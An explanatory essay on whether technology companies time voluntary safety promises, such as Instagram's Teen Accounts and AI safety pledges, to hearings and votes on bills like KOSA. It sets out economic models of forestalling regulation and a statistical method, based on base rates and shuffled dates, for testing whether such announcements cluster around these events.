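# Are Voluntary Tech Safety Commitments Timed to the Legislative Calendar?

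## What voluntary safety commitments are and which dates matter

On 17 September 2024, Instagram announced Teen Accounts, a set of stricter default settings for users under 18. That week, a committee of the US House of Representatives took up the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill on how online platforms must treat children.

Technology companies regularly make public safety promises, for example to change a product, test an AI system before releasing it, or let outsiders check their work. Some of these promises come close to a hearing, a vote, a summit or the date a new law takes effect, and critics suspect that the timing is deliberate. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, told the news site Aleteia that big tech has "a long history of announcing on the eve of a hearing". The companies tend to deny it. Antigone Davis, head of global safety at Instagram's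 parent company Meta, told Guardian Australia (2024) that parents, not any law or proposal, had driven the decision on Teen Accounts.

### What counts as a voluntary commitment

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do something for safety that no law required at the time. This definition excludes private assurances to a regulator and announcements that a company will obey a law already in force.

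Whether a commitment is voluntary can depend on the country, because laws differ. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a Children's code that requires high privacy settings by default on children's accounts unless there is a compelling reason otherwise. In the ICO's *Our statement in response to Meta's announcement to introduce teen accounts* (2024), an official welcomed the new settings as "following our engagement with them". So making teenagers' accounts private was voluntary in the United States but arguably an overdue duty in Britain. The useful measure here is additionality, which is the part of a promise that the company was not already doing and had no existing duty to do.

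Five kinds of commitment come up again and again:

- A product change alters what users get. With Teen Accounts, Meta (2024) planned to move teenagers in the US, UK, Canada and Australia onto the new settings within 60 days.
- Several companies sign a joint pledge together, usually at the invitation of a government or other host. In July 2023 seven AI companies accepted safeguards that the Biden administration had brokered, as the Associated Press reported in *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023).
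- A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is one.
- A company can endorse a bill. Snap, which runs Snapchat, came out for KOSA in January 2024, days before its chief executive testified in the Senate. An endorsement promises political support and changes nothing for users by itself.
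- A voluntary code tied to a law gives companies a recognised way to meet legal duties, though they may choose another. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, works like this alongside the EU's AI Act.

Who picks the date matters most for a study of timing. A company chooses when to launch a feature, publish a framework or back a bill. The host of a joint pledge chooses when it happens, and a code usually follows the timetable of the law it is tied to.

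The kinds of commitment also differ in what happens if a company breaks its word. News editor Joe Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described a joint pledge of September 2026 built around independent audits and internal controls. "Morally binding" suggests that the signatories answer to their conscience and reputation. A legal hook would make such a pledge firmer by letting an authority or a court act when a company breaks its own public promise.

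### The dates that matter

A legislative event is a dated step in making or applying a law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), these steps have a usual order in Congress, though many bills skip some of them. KOSA has been through most of these steps.

A bill is introduced when a member of either chamber submits it. The chamber then normally sends it to a committee, a smaller group of members who specialise in the subject. *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), from the bill tracker Plural Policy, dates the House version of KOSA to 9 April 2024. Introduction alone puts little pressure on a company, because committees receive far more bills than they can pursue and the chair decides which ones get attention.

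At a hearing, the committee listens to invited witnesses and questions them. Members do not vote on the bill, and a bill can advance without a hearing. The date still matters to a company because its chief executive may be one of the witnesses.

The committee votes at a meeting called a markup, where members propose and vote on changes to the text, then vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win, so scheduling one suggests that the bill has good prospects. A subcommittee forwarded KOSA on 23 May 2024, and the full committee approved it by voice vote on 18 September, as Miller (2024) reported in *Pair of Child Online Safety Bills Advance*. The September agenda covered 16 bills, including one about AM radio in cars (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Markup of 16 Bills, Full Committee*, 2024).

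Scheduled meetings can be cancelled. The same committee had planned to consider KOSA in June but called the meeting off, reportedly after leading House Republicans pressed the chair to delay it (The Washington Times, 2024). If a company had timed an announcement to that meeting, a list of completed votes would make the week look quiet. When a date was made public also matters. According to The Record's *Instagram to bolster privacy and safety features for millions of teen users*, the committee announced its September vote just one day before Instagram announced the features.

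A floor vote is a vote of the whole chamber. Most bills that reach the House floor go through a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no amendments and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. The Senate is slower because opponents can prolong debate unless three-fifths of the senators, usually 60, vote to limit it, and getting to that vote takes days. KOSA, combined with a children's privacy bill, met little opposition in the Senate, which passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024.

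The Senate can avoid most of this by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass a bill without a roll call, which would record how each member votes, and the bill passes unless another senator objects. According to the Senate's glossary entry for *unanimous consent*, a request that affects the schedule normally waits until the senators concerned have told their leaders that they can accept it. Insiders may therefore know that a bill is about to pass when the public calendar shows nothing, so it is hard to tell from these dates what a company knew. In March 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a children's privacy bill while a House committee was still marking up a rival package, as Tech Policy Press reported in *House GOP Moves Ahead With Kids Online Safety Package as Democrats Balk*.

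A chamber holds no votes during a recess. The official record can mislead because the Senate also holds pro forma sessions. The Senate's *Glossary* defines these as brief meetings, sometimes only several seconds long, with no business. The Senate usually holds them to satisfy the constitutional rule that neither chamber may adjourn for more than three days without the other's consent. Recesses also concentrate votes in fewer weeks, so a commitment made in a working week is more likely to fall near a vote by chance.

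Both chambers must pass the same text before a bill goes to the President, who has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. A bill that has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress dies. KOSA died that way in January 2025, and its supporters started again. In June 2026 the House passed a children's online safety package by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The package left out a provision that senators consider essential, the duty of care, which would require companies to design platforms with reasonable care for children's safety. On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved its own version of KOSA (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

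Entry into force is the date a law becomes binding. It can come months or years after the final vote, which gives companies time to adapt. After the UK's Children's code took effect in September 2021, YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s, and Facebook and Instagram began to require a date of birth, according to Biometric Update's *Data protection agencies roll out strategies for safeguarding children's data*.

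Summits belong on a separate list from legislative dates because the host sets the date and nobody votes on a bill there. The same is true of smaller meetings. On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted the large US AI companies and published an accord with six signatories the same day (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The host need not be a government. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III called, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted them. Several AI developers had accepted the principles by early December 2026.

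US states and other countries have their own legislative calendars, so one promise can fall near dates on several of them. The Australian government announced plans for a minimum age on social media a week before Meta introduced Teen Accounts. Anne Aly, an Australian minister, accused Meta of trying to "resist" the planned law, according to The Nightly's *Sweeping Instagram changes welcomed by Communications Minister, but verification tools raise questions*.

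### Five explanations for a promise near a date

Forestalling means making a promise in order to weaken, delay or prevent a law. It differs from preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote in *Blackburn Statement on Instagram Child Safety Changes Ahead of House KOSA Markup* (2024) that, "just like clockwork", the bill moves forward and the industry produces new guidelines for itself. Blackburn was a sponsor of KOSA, so her statement is good evidence that she suspected forestalling, but poor evidence of the industry's motive. Davis's denial on Meta's side is also poor evidence of motive.

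Graw Leary's version is more useful because it can be checked. She expects a company to adopt the least burdensome part of a bill, leave the rest, and then fail to follow through. The tactic may not work, though. Tom McBrien of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told The Record that Instagram's move undercut the industry's argument that laws requiring such settings would be unworkable.

Early compliance means making a change before a passed or expected law takes effect. S&P Global (2024) noted that some companies were already updating their platforms as KOSA advanced. Where a company makes a change can help identify compliance, since a company that is only complying has little reason to go beyond the places where the law applies. Meta let EU users refuse the use of their data for AI training but did not offer a similar choice in Australia. By contrast, it launched Teen Accounts in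 several countries at once. The ICO's statement points to compliance, but hardly to early compliance, because the Children's code was three years old by then.

A host-set date is a signing date chosen by whoever convened the companies. It reflects the host's schedule more than any company's strategy, although the host may also have strategic reasons for choosing it. The White House, for example, intended its 2023 commitments as a quick measure ahead of a longer push for legislation. Companies also keep some control, since each decides whether to sign and what wording to accept.

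A shared cause, such as a scandal, can lead to both a company's promise and a legislative hearing. In December 2021 Instagram announced new protections for teenagers one day before its head, Adam Mosseri, testified in the Senate, as Conservative Daily News (2021) reported. Both followed revelations about the company's internal research on harm to teenage users, which expl ​ain why the two events came in the same season but do much less to explain why they came a day apart.

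The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Instagram's Protections for Teens Reinforce the Need for Safety-by-Design Regulation* (2024) argues against a shared cause for Teen Accounts, on the grounds that Meta had faced a whistleblower, critical research and lawsuits from over 40 state attorneys general, yet acted only once KOSA had momentum. The claim that Meta acted only then is too strong, because the December 2021 protections came before KOSA existed.

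Large companies make many announcements and legislatures hold many meetings, so some will coincide by chance. To estimate how many, a researcher has to choose an event window, the number of days around an event within which a promise counts as close to it, and then calculate the base rate, the share of promises that would fall inside such windows by chance. Without a base rate, a one-day gap between a promise and an event is weak evidence that the company timed the promise.

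| Explanation | Order | Content | Later delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forestalling | Before the hearing or vote, while the outcome is open | Overlaps with the cheaper parts of the bill | Holds while the threat lasts, then weakens |
| Early compliance | Before entry into force, and usually after passage or once passage looks likely | Tracks the legal text, often only where the law will apply | Strong, because a breach will soon be illegal |
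| Host-set date | On the day of the meeting | The same text for every signatory, often general | Differs by company, whatever the date |
| Shared cause | After the scandal, on either side of the hearing | Answers the scandal, whether or not the bill does | Fades as public attention fades |
| Chance | As often after an event as before it | No special link to the bill | No different from promises made in quiet weeks |

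These predictions overlap, and order is the weakest of the three tests when used alone. A company might make a promise just before a vote that everyone expects the bill to win, either to forestall the law or to comply early. If the bill then dies, the company might drop the promise in either case, because it has got what it wanted or because it no longer needs to prepare. Telling the two motives apart therefore depends largely on the promise's content. A change that covers the costly parts of a bill looks more like preparation than an attempt to stop it.

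A promise can also have more than one explanation. A feature for millions of accounts presumably takes months to build, so a markup announced the day before cannot explain why Instagram built Teen Accounts. At most, it can explain why the company announced them on that Tuesday. A company could build a feature for a British regulator and choose the launch date with Congress in mind.

### Three questions

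Whether companies time their promises to the legislative calendar involves three questions. Do promises cluster around legislative events more than the base rate would produce? If they do, why? Do the companies keep their promises?

Dates and a base rate can show whether commitments cluster around legislative events. Establishing motive also requires the content of the promises, comparisons between companies and countries, and internal documents where they exist. To find out whether a company kept its promise, someone has to check later whether it did what it promised, on time and as described, and whether the measure is still in place.

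Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A company may keep a promise for years even though it made it only to head off a bill, or quietly drop one that it meant sincerely. A legislator deciding whether a promise can stand in for a law most needs to know whether the company will keep it, which nobody can know on the day of the announcement.

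## Why companies make promises when a law is pending

A company profits from forestalling a law with a promise only if the promise costs it less than the law would and the law's supporters accept the promise instead. Economists worked out in the 1990s when both conditions hold. They had polluting factories in mind, and much of the later evidence also comes from environmental policy. Most of this work also applies to technology companies, although an app setting is much easier to reverse than a change to a factory's equipment.

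### How a promise can head off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that getting a law passed is expensive. A law's supporters must learn how the problem affects them, find one another, agree on what to ask for and then lobby. Companies can organise more easily because there are few of them and each can work out what a rule would cost it. The model therefore sets companies' organising cost at zero.

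The model has three stages. In the first, companies choose how much to do voluntarily, which may be nothing. In the second, supporters of a law look at the companies' offer and decide whether to campaign. If they do, both sides lobby and the government adds requirements on top of the voluntary measures. In the third, the companies do business under the resulting rules. Because companies can foresee how supporters will react, they choose their offer with that reaction in mind.

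Supporters stay at home when a law would add less than the campaign would cost them:

U(V + M) − U(V) ≤ f + m

Here V is what the companies do voluntarily, M is what a law would add, U is the value supporters place on the total, f is the cost of organising, and m is the cost of lobbying. The companies can therefore prevent a campaign for the law by promising less than it would require, as long as the extra value supporters would get from the law is no more than the cost of campaigning for it. The companies will want to do this if the promise costs them less than the combined cost of the law they would otherwise face and of lobbying against it.

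In a hypothetical case, a bill would force platforms to adopt ten child-safety measures. Parents' groups value all ten at $100 million, and the first few matter most to them. Organising would cost the groups $10 million, and their lobbying costs would depend on how much they still had to gain.

| Measures promised | Value to the groups | Extra value from a law | Cost of a campaign | What the groups do |
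|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100m | $25m | Campaign |
| Five | $75m | $25m | $17m | Campaign |
| Six | $84m | $16m | $16m | Stay at home |

Six measures are enough. If each one costs the platforms $4 million, they pay $24 million instead of $50 million, which includes the $10 million they would have spent fighting the bill. The groups also do better, because they get $84 million without a fight. Without a promise, they would have spent $25 million to win $100 million, a net gain of $75 million.

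Supporters of a law gain even when a promise heads off their campaign. The promise leaves them less to win, so they are less willing to spend on lobbying, and a cheaper campaign is harder to deter. The companies therefore have to promise more. Maxwell and colleagues prove that supporters come out ahead in general, provided that one side's lobbying does little to change how effective the other side's is. They also find that if the campaign went ahead anyway, a promise would lead to stricter controls in total, because the government would cut its own requirements by less than the companies had volunteered.

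This is a serious argument for tolerating forestalling, but it holds only if the promise is binding. The paper's examples are a cleaner production process built into a plant and a legal agreement that gives an environmental group control over how a company logs a forest. A default setting or a published policy is much easier to undo, and a platform's six measures are not worth $84 million if it can drop them once the bill fails.

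In the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), Lyon answered part of this worry by arguing that citizens who find a promise insufficient can resume their campaign with the political resources they saved. That is less reassuring in Congress, where a bill that dies has to start again and its supporters may have moved on to other issues. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later model that follows companies, activists and regulators over time, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A deal that suits both sides can still be a poor one for society. In the 1998 model, lobbying already produces rules weaker than the ideal, and self-regulation can end up even further from it.

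### What the model implies about timing

The size of the promise depends on how hard it is for the bill's supporters to organise. If organising is very hard, they will never campaign, and companies need to offer nothing. As organising gets easier, companies have to offer more to prevent a campaign. If it gets easy enough, a promise big enough to prevent one may not be worth making, so companies stop offering and fight the bill. Maxwell and colleagues warn that public funding for consumer campaigns could backfire in this way and reduce voluntary action.

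The model doesn't include dates, but it implies that a company that wants to deter a campaign for a law should make its promise early, perhaps before the first hearing. This is awkward for claims about the legislative calendar, because critics complain most about promises made just before a vote. By the time a committee schedules a markup, supporters have already paid most of the cost of organising and can't get that money back. Only the remaining lobbying costs still discourage them from campaigning, so a late promise would have to be larger, or would have to persuade legislators and the public that the law is no longer needed.

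In the model, every company in an industry benefits if a proposed law is dropped, whether or not it contributed, so each would prefer the others to make the sacrifice. Companies that coordinate can head off a law in more situations than companies that act alone, which is one reason for an industry to favor joint pledges. A single company will still act if the campaign against the law would not happen without its contribution. Meta has enough teenage users that it could plausibly be in that position, but a small platform probably could not.

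### Whether threats of regulation draw out action

In the 1998 version of the paper, Maxwell and colleagues tested the main prediction, that a greater threat of regulation leads to more voluntary action, on 17 toxic chemicals. US releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although Maxwell and colleagues describe them as unregulated at the time. They compared states over those years, using membership per head of population in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. They measured pollution as releases per dollar of goods shipped by seven industries that accounted for over 70% of the total.

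Pollution might affect how many people join environmental groups, so the study replaced each state's actual membership with a prediction based on factors such as education, income and the Republican share of the vote. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases, and the relationship was highly statistically significant.

That supports the model, but not very firmly, because a state with many graduates and few Republican voters differs from other states in ways that could affect its factories without any threat of a law. Public exposure is another possible explanation, since managers may have worried about investors as much as legislators. A 1986 law made factories report their toxic releases, and the government published the first figures in June 1989. The paper cites Hamilton (1995), who found that the stock value of reporting companies fell by $4.1 million on the day of publication,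 and Konar and Cohen (1997), who found that the companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than their peers.

A government invitation may have helped as well. In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut releases of the same 17 chemicals from their 1988 level by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies faced no penalty for declining or falling short. Releases of the 17 chemicals still fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals that factories had to report. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the programme worked partly because companies took it as a hint that regulation would come next. That is possible, but the programme also offered them good publicity and some technical help.

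Lily Hsueh of Arizona State University had a better opportunity to study the effect of a regulatory threat, because this one arrived at a known time and applied mainly to one country. In June 2014 the EPA proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would limit carbon dioxide from power plants. Hsueh's study, described in *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action* (The Regulatory Review, 2018), followed the world's 500 largest companies by revenue from 2011 to 2015 and compared American companies with the rest. It measured voluntary reporting to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their emissions.

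American and foreign companies had similar average scores until 2013, but in 2014 the American scores rose more sharply. After the plan's introduction, US companies with an executive in charge of climate policy were about twice as likely to take part. Among companies that did report, those with such an executive scored about 14 points higher. Roughly five of those points were an advantage they had regardless of the plan, and the other nine appeared after its introduction.

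Legal challenges and a change of president kept the plan from taking effect, so these companies responded to a law that never bound them. Most of the world's largest companies don't run power plants, so early compliance is a poor explanation for most of the increase. Hsueh hypothesized that well-prepared companies wanted goodwill from regulators and hoped to avoid costly liabilities later.

The study is limited as evidence about the legislative calendar. Other parts of American climate policy were changing in the same two years, and annual scores can't show whether a company acted in the week of an announcement or ten months later. Reporting emissions also costs much less than cutting them. Hsueh's numbers do support the claim that a credible threat produces more low-cost voluntary action, especially from companies that already have someone responsible for that work.

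### Whether promises weaken support for a law

In the economic model, supporters of a law push for it only if they expect the benefits to exceed the costs. Real voters and officials may instead see a promise as proof that the industry is dealing with the problem, or as an admission that the problem is real.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. The experiments measured how learning about voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies restrain their own behaviour, affected participants' demand for regulation. The conservation group Audubon helped with the study of activists.

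Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The change among activists is the most surprising, since they presumably know the issue and have reason to distrust the companies. The finding about officials matters more for the timing question, because a company that can persuade officials directly has a reason to make its promise just before they decide, even if the campaign for the law is long under way and the model's first route is no longer available.

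The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. This fits the model, in which an incomplete promise leaves supporters of a law with more to gain from passing it. It also suggests that a feature on one platform would weaken a bill less than an industry-wide pledge, because legislators could still point to the platforms that have promised nothing.

These experiments show that forestalling can work, but not that any particular company attempted it. They concern pollution, and people may be less forgiving where children are involved. They also record answers given to researchers rather than votes in committee, where party leaders and opponents of the promise also have influence. The effect on a bill's chances therefore has to be estimated separately.

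### Promises from Wall Street and the chemical industry

Companies rarely say that they are trying to stop a law, but industries have sometimes been frank about it. Maxwell and colleagues quote a technical director of the American home appliance makers' association, who thought that the only way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government". They also cite a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 March 1995 that six of the biggest securities firms had agreed to tighten their controls on selling and trading derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset). The newspaper described this as an effort to head off legal restrictions.

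The chemical industry's promise is a fuller example. In the mid-1980s toxic gas from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A survey by the Chemical Manufacturers Association then found that Americans trusted the industry about as much as they trusted tobacco and nuclear power companies. According to Lyon's Cato Institute article, the association feared an onslaught of public attacks and created the Responsible Care programme. Every member had to commit formally to the programme's principles, adopt its codes of practice and use certain measures of environmental performance. The programme also had a national panel to advise the industry on behalf of communities.

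Making this a condition of membership dealt with the free-rider problem, at least on paper. According to Lyon, the programme's two main aims were to regain the public's trust and forestall excessive government intervention. A former president of the association called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate".

Responsible Care shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. Bhopal was a shared cause, but the industry was also openly trying to limit regulation. That motive doesn't make the codes of practice worthless. But Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1990 report that Union Carbide, the company behind the disaster, had already used its membership to justify refusing stricter environmental practices. A legislator weighing an industry programme today might ask whether members are using it in the same way.

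### When a company wants the law

Some voluntary changes need no political explanation because they save money. The Natural Resources Defense Council and Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions at a Michigan plant by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year. The environmental group then made a similar offer to 65 other companies, and none accepted. Lyon takes this as a sign that savings explain only a modest part of what companies do voluntarily. He thinks the chance to influence regulation explains more, but companies can use that influence to ask for a stricter rule.

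DuPont did roughly that with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. DuPont was the world's largest producer, but its patents had expired and profit margins were low. In 1987 an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, called for production to fall by half by 1999. After new scientific evidence appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop production completely by 1999 and sped up its research into substitutes. In June 1990 governments amended the agreement to require a complete phase-out by 2000.

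DuPont's promise was nearly a draft of the later rule. Lyon reports that many people credited it with bringing about the tighter standard, and explains how it could have. Regulators often don't know what a rule will cost and have good reason to doubt what companies tell them. A company that volunteers to do something shows that it is feasible and probably affordable, which makes it easier to require the same of other companies. Tom McBrien's point about Teen Accounts follows the same logic.

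DuPont also gained more than anyone from the stricter rule, because it was well ahead of its rivals in making substitutes. A company can thus make a strategic promise that encourages regulation rather than forestalling it. Lyon judges that the environmental gains from ending CFC production probably outweighed any loss of competition. He also warns that a regulator who favours a domestic company could impose a rule that hurts consumers and does little for the environment.

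The aluminium company Alcoa had a similar interest in climate law. In 2003, the president of its energy division spoke enthusiastically about the company's decision to testify in favour of mandatory legislation. Alcoa had already cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level, and it wanted any system of emission permits to give credit for past reductions. Multinationals that had to meet climate rules abroad would also have a head start if the United States adopted similar rules.

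When a company endorses a bill, as Snap did with KOSA, or calls for regulation, as some AI companies did in September 2026, it helps to ask how the cost would fall on that company and on its competitors. A company that already does most of what a bill requires gives up little by supporting it, and gains if its competitors have to catch up. It may also believe in the bill. As a rough distinction, Lyon suggests that an industry acting together is more likely to be protecting itself from regulation, while a company acting alone is more likely to be looking for an advantage over others.

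### Pledges that governments invite

A promise can forestall a law only if the law might otherwise pass. Yet *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) points out that government-sponsored voluntary agreements are not uncommon where the threat of regulation is weak. Lyon goes further and argues that in the United States they tend to appear because officials lack the votes or the legal authority for anything stronger.

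His example is President Clinton's energy tax. The administration proposed several versions in early 1993, met fierce resistance and gave up by June. Later that year it announced a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes. The company promises came after the tax had failed, as a substitute for it. A researcher who looked only at dates would find a burst of promises soon after a major legislative fight, and might wrongly conclude that they had helped to defeat the tax.

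If companies expect the government to offer a voluntary programme with subsidies once a bill fails, they have more reason to spend money defeating the bill and less reason to restrain themselves in the meantime. A government that signals it would accept a pledge in place of a law may therefore make the law less likely before any company has signed anything.

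## How to test whether commitments cluster around legislative events

Instagram's announcements of December 2021 and September 2024 each came one day before a hearing or markup, but two close dates prove little without a base rate. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared the timing of technology companies' safety promises with a base rate.

Climate researchers already have a method for testing whether two lists of dates are related. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) explains the method and applies it to 3,468 floods and 1,152 epidemic outbreaks between 1950 and 2009. About 20% of the outbreaks came within a month after a flood in the same country, more than chance would produce. The same calculation works for commitments and legislative events such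 as hearings, except that the researcher looks for commitments in the days before an event.

The steps, in order, are:

1. Write a rule for what counts as a commitment and build the list, without looking at legislative dates.
2. List the legislative events from official calendars.
3. Choose the event window.
4. Work out what share of days the windows cover, which gives the base rate.
5. Compare the number of commitments inside the windows with the number that the base rate predicts.
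6. Repeat the count with shuffled or false event dates.

### Listing the commitments

The list of commitments comes first because a researcher who knows the hearing dates will be tempted to include a borderline announcement made the day before a hearing. Ideally, the person who builds the list never sees the calendar.

Company newsrooms and blogs are a better source for a list of commitments than news articles. *SMART* (2026), a study of how people discussed #MeToo and Black Lives Matter, found significantly more news coverage around major political events than at other times. If reporters also write more about child safety in the week of a hearing, a list built from their articles will contain too many commitments from those weeks, even if companies spread them evenly over time.

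Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, offer a good model for building such a list. They set out to find every public position that 836 large American companies took on nine political issues, such as climate change and abortion, from 2008 to mid-2025. They searched three news agencies and four press-release services for fixed keywords and got 74,222 items. Software grouped the items that told the same story, and the researchers kept the earliest date for each story, which left 51,978 stories. A language model then used a written definition to pick out 9,917 stances. People checked 200 of these and found that 3.5% were not stances, and comparison with other lists suggested that the method missed fewer than 10%. A study of safety commitments would be much smaller, but it could also use fixed sources, a written definition and an error check.

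The rule also has to settle awkward cases in advance, such as features announced before they launch. Michigan Public's *Instagram unveils new teen safety tools ahead of Senate hearing* (2021) reports that some of the parental controls Instagram announced that December were not due until March. A study of timing should use the announcement date, because the suspicion is about when companies choose to make announcements. The launch date matters later, when checking whether they delivered.

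### Listing the events

Official calendars usually have the information a researcher needs. For instance, the entry for the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Big Tech and the Online Child Sexual Exploitation Crisis* (2024) lists the type of meeting, the date, time and place, and the witnesses. A database such as Digital Policy Alert helps catch gaps. Its entry *Introduced Act requiring online platforms to label political advertisements (HR 8172)* dates the bill's introduction to 30 April 2024.

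The researcher also needs a fixed rule for selecting legislative events, such as including every full-committee hearing, markup and floor vote on children's online safety. Choosing only famous hearings would bias the result, since some became famous partly because companies made announcements just before them. Bill introductions are probably best left out because they put little pressure on companies.

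Each event needs both the date it became public and the date it happened. A final calendar may show only the second. *Durbin, Graham Announce Subpoenas to Big Tech CEOs to Testify* (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2023), issued on 20 November, gave 6 December as the date of the child exploitation hearing. A week later, Axios (2023) reported that the committee was moving it to January. The committee's entry shows only the final date, 31 January 2024, so researchers have to look for old notices to find the original schedule.

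Even a complete legislative calendar omits pressure that officials apply in private. *Ruling by bullying*, an article on how officials threaten internet companies with regulation, draws on court records to argue that most communication between officials and companies happens behind closed doors. In 2021, a White House official sent Facebook an angry email two days before President Biden said in public that platforms were "killing people". Critics dispute the court's account of these exchanges, but a commitment made in response to a private email would still appear randomly timed. Companies may therefore be responding to government even if the test finds no clustering.

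### Calculating the base rate

A window of seven days before each event is a reasonable choice because it includes announcements made in the run-up to a hearing and leaves out most of the year. The researcher should choose the width before counting anything, because someone who tries many widths and reports only the one with the strongest clustering will often find a pattern in random dates. The researcher can also publish the results for other widths alongside the main one.

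In a hypothetical year, the windows around ten legislative events do not overlap and together cover 70 of 365 days, or 19%. Companies make 30 commitments that year, and the researcher finds that 12 fall inside the windows. If the companies paid no attention to the calendar, the expected number would be 30 × 70/365, or 5.8.

Chance would sometimes produce 12 or more anyway. If every day is equally likely and no promise affects the date of another, the probability is

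P(12 or more) = Σ C(30, k) × (70/365)^k × (295/365)^(30 − k) ≈ 0.007

where the sum runs from k = 12 to k = 30, and C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose which k promises fall inside. Chance alone would therefore do this well about 0.7% of the time. That is not the probability that the companies are innocent. It only shows that coincidence, under those two assumptions, is a poor explanation.

It also helps to calculate what share of the events had a promise before them. Donges and colleagues report both figures. Floods preceded about 20% of outbreaks, but only about 7% of floods had an outbreak in the following month. If all 12 promises came before the same two hearings, the researcher has learned something about those two hearings but very little about the other eight events.

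### Shuffling the dates

Neither assumption in the formula is reliable. Congress does not sit every week, and companies are unlikely to launch much at Christmas. Suppose Congress sits for 30 weeks of the invented year, and all ten windows and all 30 promises fall in those weeks. The windows then cover 70 of 210 possible days, or 33%, and the expected number of promises inside them rises to 10. Chance alone would put 12 or more inside about 28% of the time, so the same promises and hearings would no longer be evidence of clustering.

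False dates are a good way to deal with this. A computer picks ten days on which a committee could plausibly have met, counts the promises in the windows before them, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, as Donges and colleagues did with their floods. The share of false calendars with 12 or more promises in their windows replaces the probability from the formula. A researcher could also shift the whole real calendar by a few weeks, which keeps the gaps between events. A free package for the programming language R, described in *CoinCalc* (2016), runs tests of this kind, although the researcher would still have to specify which false dates are plausible.

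*Distracting from the Epstein files?* (2025) tests whether Donald Trump changed the subject on social media when news coverage of the Epstein scandal rose. It also checks whether future coverage appeared to predict his posts, and it did not. Future coverage cannot cause earlier posts, so a link would have meant something was wrong with the method. A study of company promises should run the same kind of check, using hearings that nobody had yet scheduled when the companies made their promises.

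### Two ways to get the wrong answer

A wide window and a long list of events can make almost any promise appear to match an event. With 20 events and 15-day windows, the windows cover 300 days, or 82% of the year, if none overlap. About 25 of the 30 promises would then fall inside a window by chance, and 28 or more would do so about 8% of the time. Overlapping days should count only once, so coverage may be lower. If the 20 events fell at random, it would be about 57%.

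This mistake is easy to make with technology companies because they operate in so many places. If someone adds state legislatures, the European Parliament and a few summits to the congressional calendar, every promise will soon fall near an event. One remedy is to test each calendar separately, using only promises that apply in that place.

A list can also count one decision several times, because a company picks one date for a blog post however many promises it contains. Suppose the 30 promises came from 20 posts, and the 12 inside the windows came from only five of those posts. By chance, an average of 3.8 of the 20 posts would fall inside the windows, and five or more would do so about a third of the time. The result looked impressive only because the researcher counted promises when they should have counted announcements.

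| Invented case | Days covered | Expected inside | Found inside | How often chance does as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 separate promises, ten events, seven-day windows | 19% | 5.8 | 12 | 0.7% |
| The same, but only working weeks count | 33% | 10 | 12 | 28% |
| 20 blog posts, ten events, seven-day windows | 19% | 3.8 | 5 | 33% |
| 30 separate promises, 20 events, 15-day windows | 82% | 24.7 | 28 | 8% |

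Separate posts can still depend on one another, for example when one platform copies another's feature within days. Donges and colleagues note that human activity often comes in bursts, and suggest shuffling the gaps between dates so that the false lists are as unevenly spaced as the real one. This method needs a long list of dates, so for a short list it is simpler to count each burst as a single announcement and check whether the result still holds.

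An honest count leaves fewer posts to test. Out of 20 posts, eight would have to fall inside the windows, about twice the expected number, before the probability of getting that many by chance dropped below 5%. One year of data would probably not reveal a weaker tendency to time announcements, so a useful study would have to cover several years and several companies.

### Separating the causes

If commitments do cluster around legislative events, the researcher still has to find out why. A simple first step is to compare the number of announcements just before events with the number just after. Suppose 12 fall in the seven days before events and four in the seven days after. If each announcement was equally likely to land on either side, 12 or more of the 16 would come before the events about 4% of the time. With 12 before and 10 after, the imbalance could easily be chance, since 12 or more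 of the 22 would come before about 42% of the time. A shared scandal or a busy season would then become a more plausible explanation for the cluster.

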